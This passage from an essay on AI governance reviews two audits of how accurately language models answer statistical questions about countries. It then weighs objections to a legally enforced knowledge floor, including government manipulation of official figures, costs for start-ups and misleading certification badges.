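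Outsiders can show that a closed model falls below a minimum standard for Chad, but only the developer has the training text and weights needed to find out why.

### Two audits of knowledge by country

Two audits by Jason Hung in 2026 show how much outside testing depends on its design. Both drew on a database of AI statistics, such as patents and investment, for 227 countries and territories. For *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, produced in a two-day hackathon, Hung asked Llama 3 8B for eight figures about each of 213 countries and territories. All the questions asked for 2025 values, but Meta had released the model in April 2024, so its training data couldn't have included them. The right response was to state that the information was unavailable, as the model did 44% of the time. Asking only eight questions per country also made the rankings unstable. Angola appears both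 among the 30 countries with the most refusals and among the 20 with the most numerical answers.

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) corrected several of these faults. The audit tested four much larger models, two from China, one from France and one from the United States, on 2,990 facts with known values, covering 18 indicators for years between 2010 and 2023. Hung asked for each fact in three wordings and counted an answer as accurate if it was within 10% of the true value. Of the 35,880 answers, 27.4% were accurate, 71.8% were wrong numbers, and less than 0.1% were admissions of ignorance. The rarity of such admissions supports the earlier proposal for a ceiling on wrong answers.

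The regional results were the reverse of what Hung expected. The models were most accurate on questions about Africa, at 35.1%, compared with 24.4% for Europe. Hung doesn't conclude that the models know Africa better. The more convincing of Hung's two explanations is that the questions differed between regions. Figures on the computing power used to train AI exist almost exclusively for a few rich countries, and the models got only 1.8% of the questions on computing power and model size right.

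Hung's other explanation is that a 10% tolerance favours countries with small values. Hung's example compares an answer of 40 publications, where the truth is 44, with an answer of 12,000, where the truth is 15,000. But these answers are off by 9% and 20%, so the example doesn't show any effect of size. A more likely cause is that many poor countries have values of zero for things like AI laws, which a model can get right by guessing.

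Wording also mattered. Asking how a country compared with its regional average, instead of asking for the number directly, raised accuracy from 23.5% to 31.7%. A regulator that relied on this audit would have concluded that Africa was the best-represented region, partly because of which questions had answers. An enforceable audit needs the same kinds of question for every country, and far more per country than Hung's average of about 15.

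### Objections to enforcing a floor

Governments could use a guarantee to dictate how models describe them. They could do this most obviously through official statistics, because these supply most of the answers for a test like NaijaFacts. From 2007 to 2015, Argentina's government published inflation figures far below independent estimates, and the International Monetary Fund censured it in 2013. A register of questions that accepted only official figures would have required models to repeat Argentina's false ones.

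The keeper of the register can guard against this by accepting well-supported independent figures, or by asking what the government reported instead of what inflation was. Governments should be able to propose facts and corrections like anyone else, but not to approve the final list. The keeper should publish every request they make. The floor should also be limited to checkable facts, so that no country can demand a flattering description. These rules don't remove the danger when the regulator is part of a government, since an official who can fine a developer over a floor can threaten that developer over other things. The body that writes the questions should therefore be separate from the one that imposes penalties, and preferably in a different country from the government concerned.

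Another objection is that an audit costs about the same for a start-up as for Google, so a guarantee would favour large companies. At the rate that Calderon and colleagues paid for WikiProfile, the answers for the longer illustrative audit would cost only about $300 for each domain and language. Writing and checking the questions costs much more, but a standards body could do that once for everyone.

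The objection is stronger for repairs. Small models have more trouble learning rare facts, so even a careful start-up might fail to meet a minimum standard and then drop its small, free model. The Digital Services Act avoids a similar problem by applying its stricter rules only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A law on representation could likewise require large services to meet the standard and smaller developers only to publish their scores.

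A weak floor could also become a label that makes a model look fairer than it is. A developer could advertise that Claude Opus 5 meets a floor for African culture and politics without mentioning how few African statistics it gets right. Raising the floor on a fixed schedule would help, but developers would lobby to delay each increase. A safer rule would forbid any badge or slogan that omits the domain, the floor or the lowest-scoring entities. A buyer in N'Djamena could then see that the certified model answers questions about Chad's presidents correctly but usually gets the country's vaccination rates wrong.
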